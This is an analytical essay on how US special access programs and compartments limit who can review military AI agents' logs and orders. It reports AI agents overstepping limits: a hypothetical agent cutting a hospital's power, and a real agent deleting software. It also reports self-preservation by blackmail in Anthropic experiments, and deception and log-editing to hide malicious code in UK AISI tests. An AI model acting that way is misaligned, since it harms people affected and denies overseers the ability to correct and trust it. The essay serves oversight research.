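# How compartmented secrecy limits oversight of military AI agents

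## Compartments, special access programs and the AI agents entering classified networks

Armed forces divide their most sensitive information into compartments, and an official must individually approve each person who enters one. Neither high rank nor a Top Secret clearance is enough to get in. Compartments limit how much any one spy or careless employee knows and can therefore give away, but they also mean that only the people inside a compartment can notice when something has gone wrong there.

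Commercial AI models have run on classified US military networks since late 2024, and during 2026 the Pentagon began moving from chatbots toward AI agents. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools such as databases, code or networks to pursue a task over many steps, with little human input between steps. Agents will make some mistakes that people need to catch. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether compartments leave too few people able to catch them, because the US government publishes most of its access rules but very little about what the agents are doing.

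### Levels, clearances and compartments

Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information* (2009), sets one classification scheme for the whole US government. DW lists three main levels: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. The level depends on the harm a leak could do, from "damage" to national security for Confidential to "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. A clearance is a finding that the government may trust a person with information up to a given level.

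A clearance alone does not give a person access to classified information. According to the IT Law Wiki's summary of the order, the person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know, meaning that their official duties require the particular information. Whoever holds the information decides whether that need exists. A government briefing booklet hosted by The Black Vault, an archive of released documents, tells employees to confirm the identity, clearance and need to know of anyone who asks. Even ordinary secrecy therefore depends on individual employees deciding whether to share information with particular colleagues.

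Compartments further restrict access to a list of named people. Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is classified information about intelligence sources and methods, or derived from them, such as a transcript that would reveal a tapped cable. Intelligence agencies keep it in separate control systems, and a person needs approval for each. The Defense Department also has special access programs (SAPs), which are classified programs with security measures beyond those normal for their classification level. These measures can include special eligibility reviews, polygraph tests and cover, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2013). A SAP may protect intelligence work, weapons under development or operations. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) allows SAP protection only when a statute requires it, or when the threat to specific information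 is exceptional and normal security is not enough.

Special access programs (SAPs) can contain other SAPs. The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024) puts broad "umbrellas" at the top, compartments beneath them and sub-compartments beneath those. Each of these counts as a separate SAP. Officials must place each secret at the lowest tier possible, which limits how many people have access to it. To be "read in" to a SAP, a person must be approved, attend a briefing and sign an agreement. John Plumb, then the Pentagon's head of space policy, complained in Government Executive's *Some secret military programs are getting a little less secret* (2024) that SAP controls make it "very difficult to talk back and forth even between components" of the department.

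The government admits that an acknowledged SAP exists but keeps its details secret, while even the existence of an unacknowledged SAP is secret, so outsiders don't know to ask about it. The Secretary of Defense may also exempt an unacknowledged SAP from the standard reports to Congress if those reports would harm national security, which makes it a waived SAP. Under the U.S. Code, the withheld information goes only to the chairman and ranking minority member of each defense committee. *Title 10, §119*, PolicyRisk's plain-language guide to the statute, identifies those committees as Armed Services and Appropriations in both chambers, with their defense subcommittees. Counting only the full committees, that is eight people.

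A hypothetical mission shows how these rules determine who can see what. A convoy has to pass a hostile port at night, and a cyber unit plans to blind the port's radar for an hour with classified software. The convoy's timetable is Secret. Intercepted calls that reveal the radar crew's shift changes are Top Secret and SCI. The software and the plan for using it are in separate sub-compartments of an unacknowledged SAP. The plan includes the unit's orders, which allow it to interfere with the radar but forbid it to touch the port's power supply, because that supply also serves a hospital.

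| Person | Timetable | Intercepts | Software | Plan and orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics officer with a Secret clearance | Yes | No | No | No |
| Intelligence analyst with a Top Secret clearance and SCI approval | Only if the job requires it | Yes | No | No |
| Engineer who wrote the software | No | No | Yes | No |
| Mission commander | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Veteran auditor with a Top Secret clearance, read in to neither sub-compartment | No | No | No | No |

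Even a skilled auditor with the highest clearance cannot examine a compartmented program without a need to know and a place on its access list.

### What an agent does that a chatbot does not

A chatbot only returns text, so a person has to read it and decide what to do before it has any effect in the world.

An agent works in a loop. The model receives an instruction and a set of tools, then produces a command for one of them, such as a database query. Ordinary software carries out the command and returns the result to the model, which produces the next command, until the task is finished or something stops it. *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (Breaking Defense, 2026) gives replying to emails and updating software as examples of tasks. By the time a person looks, the emails have gone out and only the action log remains. This is the record of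 the agent's instructions, tool calls, outputs and any visible reasoning.

Suppose the cyber unit gives the port job to an agent. The agent finds that the radar and the power supply share a controller and that cutting the power is the quickest way to blind the radar, so it cuts the power. The software's log shows a command sent to a controller and the radar going dark, which was the purpose of the mission. The engineer reading that log would see a success, and would have to read the orders to know that cutting the power violated them.

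Civilian agents have already made broadly similar mistakes. Breaking Defense, citing the Financial Times, describes an Amazon agent called Kiro that was supposed to upgrade a piece of software. It reportedly deleted all of the software to start again, without asking anyone, and caused a 13-hour outage.

*Accenture contractor's Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network* (Constantin, 2026) relays an investigation by the magazine WIRED. According to the magazine's sources, an employee of the contractor Accenture gave login credentials to an agent running on a personal account with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The agent was there to write code and set up cloud servers. The credentials gave it administrative access and a way around the normal login controls, and it ran for two months. It appears to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website that a US standards agency had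 flagged as high risk. Accenture says an independent investigation found the allegations "without merit", but did not say who investigated. The Defense Department would not comment. The network, NIPRNet, is unclassified, so compartmented secrecy does not explain how the agent ran for that long.

### How far deployment has gone

The Pentagon grades its cloud systems by Impact Level. Level 5 is for sensitive but unclassified data, and Level 6 is for data up to Secret. Breaking Defense describes Level 7 as "a semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems (*Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026).

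Nearly all the military agents that outsiders can count are at Level 5, on GenAI.mil, a platform that opened in December 2025. Agent Designer, a Google tool on the platform, lets staff build an agent by describing what they want. Staff built more than 103,000 agents in under five weeks and used them about 180,000 times a week, an official told Breaking Defense in April. By the end of June, the Pentagon's AI office was reporting "hundreds of thousands" of agents and 1.6 million users (CDAO, 2026). OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined the platform on August 31, also at Level 5 (Vincent, 2026).

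These figures probably overstate how much the agents do on their own. *Launch of Agent Designer*, from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), describes the products as "custom AI assistants" that perform multi-step tasks and take in several sources of data. Popular ones draft after-action reports, which a human is supposed to check before submitting. In September, months after the tool appeared, an official quoted in Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, complained, "I can't build agents," because GenAI.mil offered no way to connect its models to other programs, or even to an inbox. Many of the hundreds of thousands of agents may therefore be closer to saved chatbot instructions than to software that acts on a network.

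The main public event on the classified side came on May 1, 2026, when the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced deals with eight companies to put their AI on Level 6 and Level 7 networks for "lawful operational use". The eight are Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon Web Services, the chipmaker NVIDIA, the startup Reflection, and SpaceX, which by then had absorbed xAI. But some of the companies were still finalizing contracts that day, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense. In *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight had authorization to operate on the networks, and in *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, Federal News Network found no date for when the models would arrive. The Federal News Network article also quotes Andrew Mapes, a Pentagon AI official, on plans to extend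 GenAI.mil itself to Levels 6 and 7. If that extension includes Agent Designer, the agent boom could repeat itself on classified networks.

In a letter of July 6, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the department had not given Congress or the public meaningful detail about how it planned to use the tools or what testing and safeguards it had in place. She asked, among other questions, whether it used AI in any military context without human oversight.

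By September at least some of the new models were in use. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of classified work had moved off Claude, after a dispute in which Anthropic refused to drop limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. All the work on Maven, the targeting and intelligence system built by Palantir, had already moved. Michael said Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT better and found Grok faster, according to Vincent. Commercial models other than Claude are therefore working inside a system used for war, but it is unclear from his account whether they work as chatbots or as agents.

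The clearest official sign of these agents is Agent Network, a targeting tool that the Pentagon announced on June 25. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, its agents "continuously scan defense intelligence and operational systems" and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The regional commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe are partners. The announcement gives no classification level, but systems holding military intelligence and operational plans are mostly classified, so the agents will probably work on classified networks. The department says that Agent Network does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders make every decision. That assurance covers the final decision but not the search that produces the options. Commanders do not see the records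 an agent passed over, so an error in the search would be visible only in the log.

MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* adds that the department wants agents to be available through a common network so that units do not have to build their own. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, a defense intelligence security official not directly involved in the program conceded that knowing how every agent is performing is a major challenge. The article goes further and calls governing all of them nearly impossible.

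Doctrine is moving the same way. In April the military revised its targeting manual without announcing the change, according to Bloomberg reporting carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The revised manual describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It describes current practice as a human initiating each action. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

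Army Cyber Command has given the most concrete account of agents at work. According to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026), Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank said on October 12 that a task force had "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team made up of agents. The task force trains the agents, runs them in a sandbox (a sealed test environment) and then gradually lets them into the Army's part of the Defense Department network. Human operators check an agent's work and retrain it before moving on to the next task. Eubank said none of the agents "have strayed to this point", and the command plans to loosen the restrictions as they improve. The supervision is close if it works as described, and the task force behind it started with nearly a dozen people. In his reported remarks, Eubank did not make clear whether the agents touch classified parts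 of the network, and the statement that none had strayed comes from the command that runs them.

Earlier in the year, however, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Scientific American that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*). She said it sat on top of existing software in tightly controlled parts of the classified environment and had no connection to "effectors", meaning anything that could launch a weapon or otherwise act on the world. *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026), published in the same weeks, cites people familiar with the Iran campaign who called Claude "central" to it. Both accounts can be true, since a model that only sorts and summarizes intelligence can be central to a campaign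 that hit more than 2,000 targets in its first days.

Kahn's description dates from early March 2026, before the May agreements, Agent Network and Eubank's remarks, and it concerned a model that the Pentagon has since largely removed. It is good evidence that classified use began with chatbots, but it provides little evidence about December.

No public source appears to confirm that an AI agent is running inside a SAP. The May announcement does not mention SAPs, and approval for Level 7 would not show that agents are running in them, because the department's rules have separate officials authorize the information systems that SAPs use. This lack of confirmation is only weak evidence that no agents are running in SAPs, since nobody would announce an agent inside an unacknowledged program. Agents will probably enter SAPs, though this is an inference from how hard the department is pushing AI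 into targeting, intelligence and cyber operations, where many of its most protected secrets lie.

### The argument in four premises

The case for thinking that compartments weaken oversight of agents can be set out as follows.

1. Catching an agent's wrong action takes someone or something that can see both the action and the mission's orders.
2. Access rules cap who may see them.
3. The cap leaves fewer reviewers, and less connected records, than the agents' activity requires.
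4. Nothing else makes up the shortfall.

If all of this is true, some wrong actions will go unnoticed inside compartments that reviewers would have caught elsewhere.

Compartment rules cap access by design. A reviewer needs the orders only to catch mistakes that look like success to anyone who has not read them, such as the power cut at the port. A security monitor with no information about the mission could flag cruder failures, such as an agent sending passwords to an outside website, which is misbehavior whatever its orders were. An automated monitor could also have access to both the log and the orders, though a person with access would still have to read its alerts.

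Whether the cap leaves too few reviewers depends on how much work the agents do. Forty people who know their mission well might monitor one slow agent better than a large office monitors thousands of agents. The Pentagon has published weekly usage figures for unclassified agents but nothing comparable for classified ones, so outsiders have to estimate the classified agents' workload.

The argument depends most on the claim that nothing else fills the gap, because a single good substitute would disprove it. Some candidates exist on paper. The Department of Defense already requires the officials responsible for SAPs to maintain a dedicated staff for security, audit, compliance and cybersecurity. Its SAP policy also lets specialists see what their duties require without a detailed briefing on the program. Its examples are contract audits, polygraph examinations, sweeps for listening devices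 and joint inspections. Reviewing an agent's log this way is harder, because nobody could judge the power cut at the port without knowing about the hospital, whereas an auditor can check an invoice without knowing what the weapon is for. The company that built the model might also notice trouble, to the extent that contracts and isolated networks let it see how the model is used.

Another objection is that giving more people access may not be what oversight of military agents needs most. The Accenture case supports this if WIRED's sources are right, because that agent ran for two months on an unclassified network and reviewers did not catch it, even though no compartment kept them out.

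## Who may be admitted to a compartment

How people get into a special access program (SAP) determines whether access rules cap the number of people who can check an agent. Most of the admission rules are public. DoD Instruction 5205.11 (2024) covers how the Department of Defense runs SAPs, and the department's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025) gives the procedures. Neither document sets a general maximum size for a program, but every newcomer depends on someone already inside and on an official who agrees that the newcomer is necessary.

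The manual requires all programs to keep secret the number of SAPs and the number of people in them. Outsiders can therefore work out how people gain access but not how many have it. Congress is an exception, because the rules name the posts whose holders are admitted.

### Getting one auditor into one program

The veteran auditor from the port mission has a Top Secret clearance but has not been admitted to either of the mission's sub-compartments. Suppose she wants to compare the agent's log, which is in the software sub-compartment, with the orders, which are in the other one.

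Someone already inside the same SAP has to nominate her for access. The manual forbids people to nominate themselves, or to nominate anyone for a program they are not in, so a colleague in another compartment cannot do it. The nominator files a program access request explaining why her duties require the information. One request can cover both sub-compartments if the same official approves access to each. Unless someone senior intervenes, she needs a nomination from the mission commander or a member of the unit whose agent she intends to check.

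A vetting official then confirms that the candidate has the right clearance, that the government's continuous vetting system covers her, and that she has completed a security questionnaire within the past year. The official can recommend a closer look but cannot turn her down. She must also accept that she may face a random counterintelligence polygraph, although the result cannot be the only ground for refusing her. A security officer or the program's manager reviews her need to know and agrees or objects.

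The access approval authority, an official appointed by the organization that manages or oversees the program, decides who is admitted. Under the Department of Defense's SAP policy, access must stay "strictly limited to the minimum number of personnel necessary", and each person must contribute to "program execution or oversight". Because oversight counts, the rules do not exclude an auditor merely because she has no part in running the program. The official must still decide whether another auditor is necessary, and the policy contains no test for this.

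An official who refuses a nomination must record a reason. The nominator may try again with a fuller justification, but only through the same office. If the official approves, the auditor must sign a nondisclosure agreement before she gets the briefing. The agreement still binds her after she leaves the program. She loses her access if she spends more than 180 days away on another assignment and has no continuing need for access.

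Some programs limit the number of people who may have access. Under the manual, the offices that manage SAPs may set quotas or tie access to a fixed set of positions, called billets. Security staff and the people who run the program's computer systems count toward the limit. A person who reads agent logs would presumably count too, so a program with a full quota would have to remove someone or request a larger quota before adding a reviewer.

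### Strategic Enabler and Joint Force Integration programs

The department also sorts SAPs by how widely it wants to share them. Joint Force Integration programs are for capabilities and information that different parts of the military should be able to use together. Strategic Enabler programs protect what the department considers important to "strategic competition", and their definition calls for "more limited and restrictive sharing".

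| Question | Joint Force Integration | Strategic Enabler |
|---|---|---|
| Does it help if the candidate could connect related programs? | Yes | No, the approving official must ignore it |
| How far down can approval authority go? | To the lowest practical level of the organization | No lower than the organization's SAP office or the program manager |
| Does earlier admission to a similar SAP ease entry? | It can, if the need to know is valid and nothing new counts against the person | No |

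The department does not explain why Strategic Enabler programs need the tighter rules, but the reason is probably that programs differ in how widely they must be shared to be useful. Planners cannot build an operation around a weapon they have never heard of, so a weapon kept too secret goes unused. A method for reading a rival's messages, by contrast, may lose all its value once the rival learns of it, and few people need to know how it works.

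These differences would affect anyone who reviewed agents across several programs. In a Joint Force Integration program, the approving official considers whether a candidate could help related programs collaborate and innovate. A reviewer who noticed the same agent failing in two places might qualify on that basis, although the rule does not mention checking for mistakes. In Strategic Enabler programs, which the department shares least, the official is not allowed to consider this benefit and must base each admission on that program's own need, so cross-program review is hardest to arrange there.

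### Access through a higher tier or a post

A person with access to one SAP inherits access to the SAPs beneath it without a separate nomination for each, unless the director of the department's SAP central office makes an exception. In the port mission, an auditor with access to the tier above both sub-compartments could read both the log and the orders.

The director can also designate portfolios, which give access to many programs at once. The broadest arrangement gives certain people access to all of the department's SAPs because of their organization and post. The Deputy Secretary of Defense must approve this arrangement every year, and the director then approves the individuals. The instruction does not list the posts or their number.

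The department already accepts that some people need to see across compartments, and its rules provide a way to admit them because of the posts they hold. This weakens the case that compartments prevent oversight. But people with access to a program may not know what goes on in it. Under the manual, a person with access to an umbrella or a portfolio does not need a briefing on every sub-compartment. Security staff may instead tell the person where to find the information. Someone could have the right to read about dozens of sub-compartments and never have opened the files on most of them. The posts on the yearly list are also likely to be senior, though this is a guess, and senior officials are unlikely to spend much of their time reading agent logs.

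### What Congress may see

Members of the defense committees may see every ordinary special access program within their committee's area. Members of the intelligence committees may see only those that the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense designates as intelligence or intelligence-related. Other members of Congress need the central office's approval, after its director has consulted the chairs and ranking members. If a chair or ranking member objects, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary decides.

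The U.S. Code's *Special access programs* section requires the Secretary of Defense to report on special access programs (SAPs) to the congressional defense committees by March 1 each year. A new SAP cannot start until the committees have had 30 days' notice, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute. Congress therefore learns of most programs before they begin, which puts it in a stronger position than almost any other outsider.

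Staff access is narrower, and members depend on staff for most detailed work. On each of the four defense committees, one professional staff member from each party, eight people in all, may have access to all the non-waived SAPs in the committee's area. Staff directors can request access to non-waived programs for individual staff. A member's personal staff may not have access to any SAP. A senator with an expert on AI agents on her personal staff could therefore receive a SAP briefing, but could not bring the expert or describe the briefing to him afterwards.

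On the House and Senate Armed Services and Appropriations committees, the rules for waived SAPs give access to each committee's chair, ranking member, staff directors and one designated security manager. The instruction refers elsewhere to a staff director and a minority staff director, so "staff directors" most likely means two people. That makes five people per committee and 20 in all, eight of them elected.

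This total of about 20 assumes that every post is filled, that nobody holds two of them, that the Secretary approves no extra people, and that each Appropriations committee counts once. Other readings of the rules give larger totals:

- If each Appropriations defense subcommittee has its own five people, the total is 30.
- If the waived program is an intelligence program, the two intelligence committees add ten.
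- The four party leaders in the House and Senate may each nominate one aide for access to "all DoD SAPs". This wording conflicts with the rule that only the committees' designated people may see waived programs. If it overrides that rule, it adds four.

Even with all three additions, the total is 44. The number has also changed over time. The US Air Force's policy directive *Special Access Programs* (2017) lists the same people except the security manager, for a total of 16 under the original assumptions.

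The U.S. Code requires the Secretary to decide on waivers case by case and to justify each one to the chairs and ranking members. A committee of senior defense officials must review every waived program annually to see whether it still needs the waiver. But the budget documents that justify a waived program's funding go only to the committee staff directors, so even among those 20 people, most do not receive them.

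In 2021 Congress tried to protect its access. The U.S. Code's *Programs managed under alternative compensatory control measures* section, which mainly concerns a looser kind of compartment, now also covers SAPs. It forbids the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence from taking any action that would limit the defense committees' access to classified programs within their jurisdiction. Read literally, this prohibition seems to conflict with a rule that hides waived programs from most committee members. The department's 2024 instruction kept that rule, so its officials evidently think the two are compatible.

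For the looser compartments, the same section requires an annual report to Congress that covers each program's costs and milestones and briefly describes the program. A committee could learn from such a report that a cyber program was late or over budget, but it would not learn that an agent had cut a hospital's power.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, could look more closely. Its staff can enter a special access program (SAP), but only for a specific project. Unless legislation has already assigned GAO the work, the director of the SAP central office must first consult the chairs and ranking members of the defense committees. Project-by-project access suits an audit with a defined subject, such as why a program costs so much, but it suits oversight of AI agents less well because a reviewer may need to read many ordinary logs before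 finding one that shows a problem.

### Officials with a right to look

Inside the executive branch, several overseers have formal rights that go well beyond those of GAO.

The department's inspector general investigates waste, crime and misconduct. The Department of Defense's *DoD Office of Inspector General Access to Records and Information* (2024) requires that the inspector general's staff have timely access to all records that fall within the office's duties, whatever their classification. They must still file a program access request with the SAP central office before they can see SAP records. Only the Secretary of Defense can withhold certain kinds of record from them, on grounds set by law. An organization that objects to a request has 15 working days to do so in writing, and the inspector general then has 15 more to bring the objection to the Secretary. A dispute can therefore take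 six weeks to reach the Secretary, and the instruction sets no deadline for a decision.

The Senior Intelligence Oversight Official has the strongest formal right of access. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD: Intelligence Secrecy Must Yield to Internal Oversight* (2017), a 2017 directive gives this official "complete and unrestricted access" to information about the department's intelligence activities, including intelligence SAPs. Intelligence agency heads must also let internal overseers speak to any employee, and may not punish people who report activities they reasonably believe to be improper. The Federation added that it was unclear from outside how well the system was working. The department's 2024 SAP policy still relies on the directive for audits. But the right covers only intelligence work. A unit that blinds a radar to protect a convoy might well label the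 job a military operation, which could put it outside this official's right of access.

The Information Security Oversight Office oversees the government's classification system. President Obama's Executive Order 13526 provides that the office's director "shall be afforded access" to SAPs. The Air Force's 2017 directive on SAPs did not mention this right. In *US Air Force Updates Policy on Special Access Programs*, Aftergood (2017) pointed out the omission. Mark Bradley, then the office's director, called it an error and said he would take it up with the Air Force.

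The omission did not cancel the right, since an Air Force directive cannot override a presidential order. It was probably a drafting mistake, and a single mistake from nine years ago is weak evidence of a wider problem. But it does show how such a right could be overlooked in practice. An Air Force program manager who relied on the directive would have found instructions about the Air Force's own inspector general, its auditor general and six congressional committees, but nothing to suggest that the Information Security Oversight Office could request access. The department's 2024 SAP policy mentions the office only once, to name the official who deals with the office on policy and regulations.

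The same Air Force directive required that the service's general counsel have access to every SAP in which the service takes part, and enough lawyers to review them all for legality. This standing access does not depend on anyone asking for it or first suspecting a problem. But the port mission would pass a legal review, because its orders forbade touching the power supply and the violation happened later, in a command that the agent chose.

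### Why the right may go unused

So many people are entitled to look that, in a legal sense, the rules barely cap access. Hardly any compartment is closed to every overseer, and under the SAP policy, oversight is a reason to admit somebody. An argument against compartments would therefore fail if it claimed that nobody outside a program may lawfully inspect an agent's log.

Even an overseer with a right to ask has to know what to ask about. To discover the power cut at the port, the inspector general would need to know that the program exists, that the unit used an agent, and that something in the agent's log conflicted with the orders.

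The program's existence is the easiest to discover, even for an unacknowledged SAP. Investigators could ask the central office for a list of programs, since it keeps a single database of who has access to what and already receives the inspector general's requests. The agent is harder to find because the 2024 instruction does not require programs to tell the inspector general when they start using one. The conflict with the orders is the hardest to discover because even people with access to both documents might regard the mission as a success.

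A tip from a member of the unit who noticed the problem could solve this. The manual does not require people to get management's approval before they report fraud, waste, abuse or corruption. However, complaints about a SAP must go through special channels instead of the ordinary ones. The security director of the organization managing the program provides these channels. They protect the secret and may work well for somebody who knows that a colleague has stolen money, but they are less useful when people in the program do not realize anything has gone wrong.

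People outside the compartment can also see harm. If the hospital lost power, local newspapers might report it. But an investigator who read the story would have no reason to connect it with an American cyber unit unless they already knew about the operation.

None of this prevents an overseer from inspecting a program without a tip. The existing rules seem to allow the inspector general to request a sample of agent logs from several programs every few months. The department's test office also selects weapons and other acquisition SAPs for oversight, as far as its staffing permits. The premise should therefore be that the rules limit who sees an agent's actions and orders in the ordinary course of work, but let a larger group of officials inspect them if they have a reason and the staff. This weaker premise is still enough for the argument, because a mistake that looks like success gives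 those officials no reason to inspect.

### The case for short lists

A short list lowers the risk of a leak, because each person on it might sell a secret, mention it to a friend or leave it on the wrong computer. If, for illustration, each person had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak that year from a list of *n* people would be 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is about 2% for 20 people, 18% for 200 and 86% for 2,000. The true rate is unknown and surely differs from program to program, but at any plausible rate the chance of a leak rises with the length of the list.

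Short lists also make leaks easier to trace. The department's database records who has access to each program, and each person's personnel file covers their foreign travel, foreign contacts and security violations. Investigators can work through 20 files far more quickly than 2,000, and people who know this have a reason to be careful. Short lists also save security staff time, because they have to train each person, brief them before foreign travel and check their questionnaire every year.

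Responsibility can also be clearer in a small group. If 40 people know that only they could notice an agent breaking its orders, each has a strong reason to pay attention, whereas each of thousands who can read the log may assume that somebody else is reading it. But a small group makes responsibility clear only if somebody in it has the job of comparing what the agent did with what its orders allowed. The manual assigns duties to program managers, security officers, vetting officials and the people who account for classified material, and none of those roles involves that comparison.

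The department has sometimes decided that its lists were too short. In January 2024 it announced a policy that discouraged SAP status for space programs, in the hope of letting in more allies and companies. Under the policy, a program needs a technical reason for SAP protection, not just a military service's preference, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD completely rewrites classification policy for secret space programs* (2024). The change shows that officials weigh the benefits of secrecy against its drawbacks and sometimes change their minds, but it was a judgment about sharing technology and does not show that the department thinks short lists weaken oversight.

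The security case is weakest against adding a few reviewers to a single program. On the illustrative figures above, adding three people to a list of 200 would raise the yearly chance of a leak from 18.1% to 18.4%. The case against a reviewer who reads across many programs is much stronger, because a spy in that job could betray 50 compartments at once, which compartments are supposed to prevent. The department already takes this risk for the officials on its yearly list, and it could admit a small team of reviewers through the same kind of position-based access. It would have to decide that catching an agent's mistakes is worth the risk of a few more people knowing that much.

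## Telling ordered secrecy from an agent's own concealment

An overseer who gets into a compartment still has to judge which concealment the mission requires. Armed forces hide their movements, disguise their equipment and feed false information to enemies, and agents working for them will do some of this. But an agent might also hide things that nobody told it to hide, including from the people responsible for it. The action log can look the same in both cases, so a reviewer may need the mission's orders to tell them apart.

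### Concealment that the mission orders

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff manual *JP 3-13.4* defines military deception as deliberately misleading an enemy's decision-makers so that they act in ways that help the mission. Before the Normandy landings, for example, the Allies convinced the Germans that any invasion through France would come at the Pas-de-Calais. Deception usually goes together with operations security, which means identifying the details that would give a plan away and hiding them from the enemy. Cover, such as a false identity, hides who is acting or why.

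Some of this work would suit an AI agent. The manual suggests protecting military networks by building false servers and filling them with imitation traffic and false data. An agent could write thousands of fake messages in an afternoon, and a reviewer who did not know about the plan might think the agent was fabricating records.

Many reviewers would not know about the plan. The manual applies strict need-to-know rules to every aspect of each deception, and planners work on deceptions in an access-controlled process separate from the main planning group. The manual also warns that a commander's own staff may mistake the false information for real information, and tells headquarters to set up procedures for distinguishing the two.

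Concealment is ordered if someone with authority told the agent to hide something from an adversary. It is unordered if the agent hides its actions from its own overseers and nobody with authority told it to. Some cases fall in between. For example, an agent that invents a false identity to fool an enemy engineer without being told to has exceeded its orders, but its overseers can still find out if the log records what it did.

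US doctrine rules out some orders. Under the Joint Chiefs' manual, military deception may not target or mislead Congress, the American public or the American news media. The Marine Corps' newer doctrine repeats the ban, according to *After a Decade, the Marine Corps Releases New Deception Doctrine* (2024). An Army manual quoted by FAS adds the US government as a whole, which would presumably include an inspector general, and requires legal staff to review all deception activities. Secret orders therefore could not justify an agent's lie to a congressional committee. But the bans cover only misleading people, and officials may still lawfully tell most people nothing about a secret program.

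### Evidence that agents conceal things unasked

The best-known experiments on AI models acting against the people in charge of them come from Anthropic. In 2025 its researchers gave Claude control of a fictional company's email account, which revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown, as Graves recounts in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (2026). Anthropic then tried similar setups on 16 models from several developers, and most showed some tendency to blackmail. In other setups, models leaked confidential information. Claude resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of scenarios that threatened its goals or existence, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats*.

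The researchers invented the company, planted the affair and the shutdown, and told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The 96% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often a deployed agent would misbehave. Blackmail is also not concealment, since the model openly threatened its target. The experiments are evidence that a model may act against its overseers without being told to, which is a reason to worry that it might also hide things from them.

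Anthropic later blamed internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, and it changed how it trained its models. In May 2026 it reported a blackmail rate "near zero" for Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Graves. But the fix did not cover everything. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described four more failures in leading models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and mislabeling.

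Other evidence is closer to concealment. Graves describes Claude Mythos Preview cheating on a training task. Anthropic used a tool that partly translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language, and the translation indicated that the model was considering how to avoid detection. A reviewer who read only the model's output might have missed this.

In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported that agents had acted against real people and organizations during a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of the challenge's 122 runs, agents did things on the live internet that went beyond the test. In the most serious run, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created false identities to win over its maintainer. When somebody challenged the code, the agent edited some of its earlier activity to make it look harmless,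 according to Khaleej Times' *UK's AI safety test exposes how agents insert malicious codes* (2026). A human reviewer spotted the code and rejected it.

AISI said that nobody had instructed the agent to deceive and that deception "emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task", according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). The conditions were unusually permissive, because AISI had deliberately provided internet access and had some of the models' safety filters switched off. AISI could not establish how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario. The agent's known targets were outsiders, so this is strong evidence of uninstructed deception but weaker evidence that an agent will deceive its own overseers.

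In a May 2026 report, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, documented 44 incidents inside AI companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some of these agents tried to hide what they had done, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The count doesn't measure how common the behavior is, since the companies' agents must have carried out a vast number of tasks without incident, but the cases show that agents have hidden things from their own side during real work. Catching them may also be getting harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in December, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that AISI's tests indicate models are becoming harder to monitor.

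All of these cases come from civilian work, where hiding things is usually suspicious in itself, whereas a military deception can require it.

### What a reviewer cannot tell without the orders

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines an AI system's monitorability as how well people can tell what the system is doing and whether it is "functioning as intended". A reviewer with only the log may be able to tell what an agent did, but not whether its commanders intended it.

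Suppose the agents in one program conceal something 1,000 times in a month. They are ordered to in 990 of these cases and do it on their own in the other 10. If the cases look identical in the log, a reviewer who hasn't seen the orders can only decide what share of them to flag. Flagging all 1,000 would catch all 10 unordered cases but raise 990 false alarms. Flagging a random tenth would catch about one unordered case and raise about 99 false alarms. About 99% of her alarms will be false whatever share she flags.

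Real cases will differ, and a good reviewer would find some clues. But someone inside the secret program has to answer each false alarm, and the answer may reveal a deception to a person who was not supposed to know about it. Under the Joint Chiefs' manual, even the existence of a deception is critical information that needs protection. A reviewer who has heard "that was ordered" 99 times will also be inclined to believe it the hundredth time, and a unit that wanted to avoid embarrassment could give the same answer without checking.

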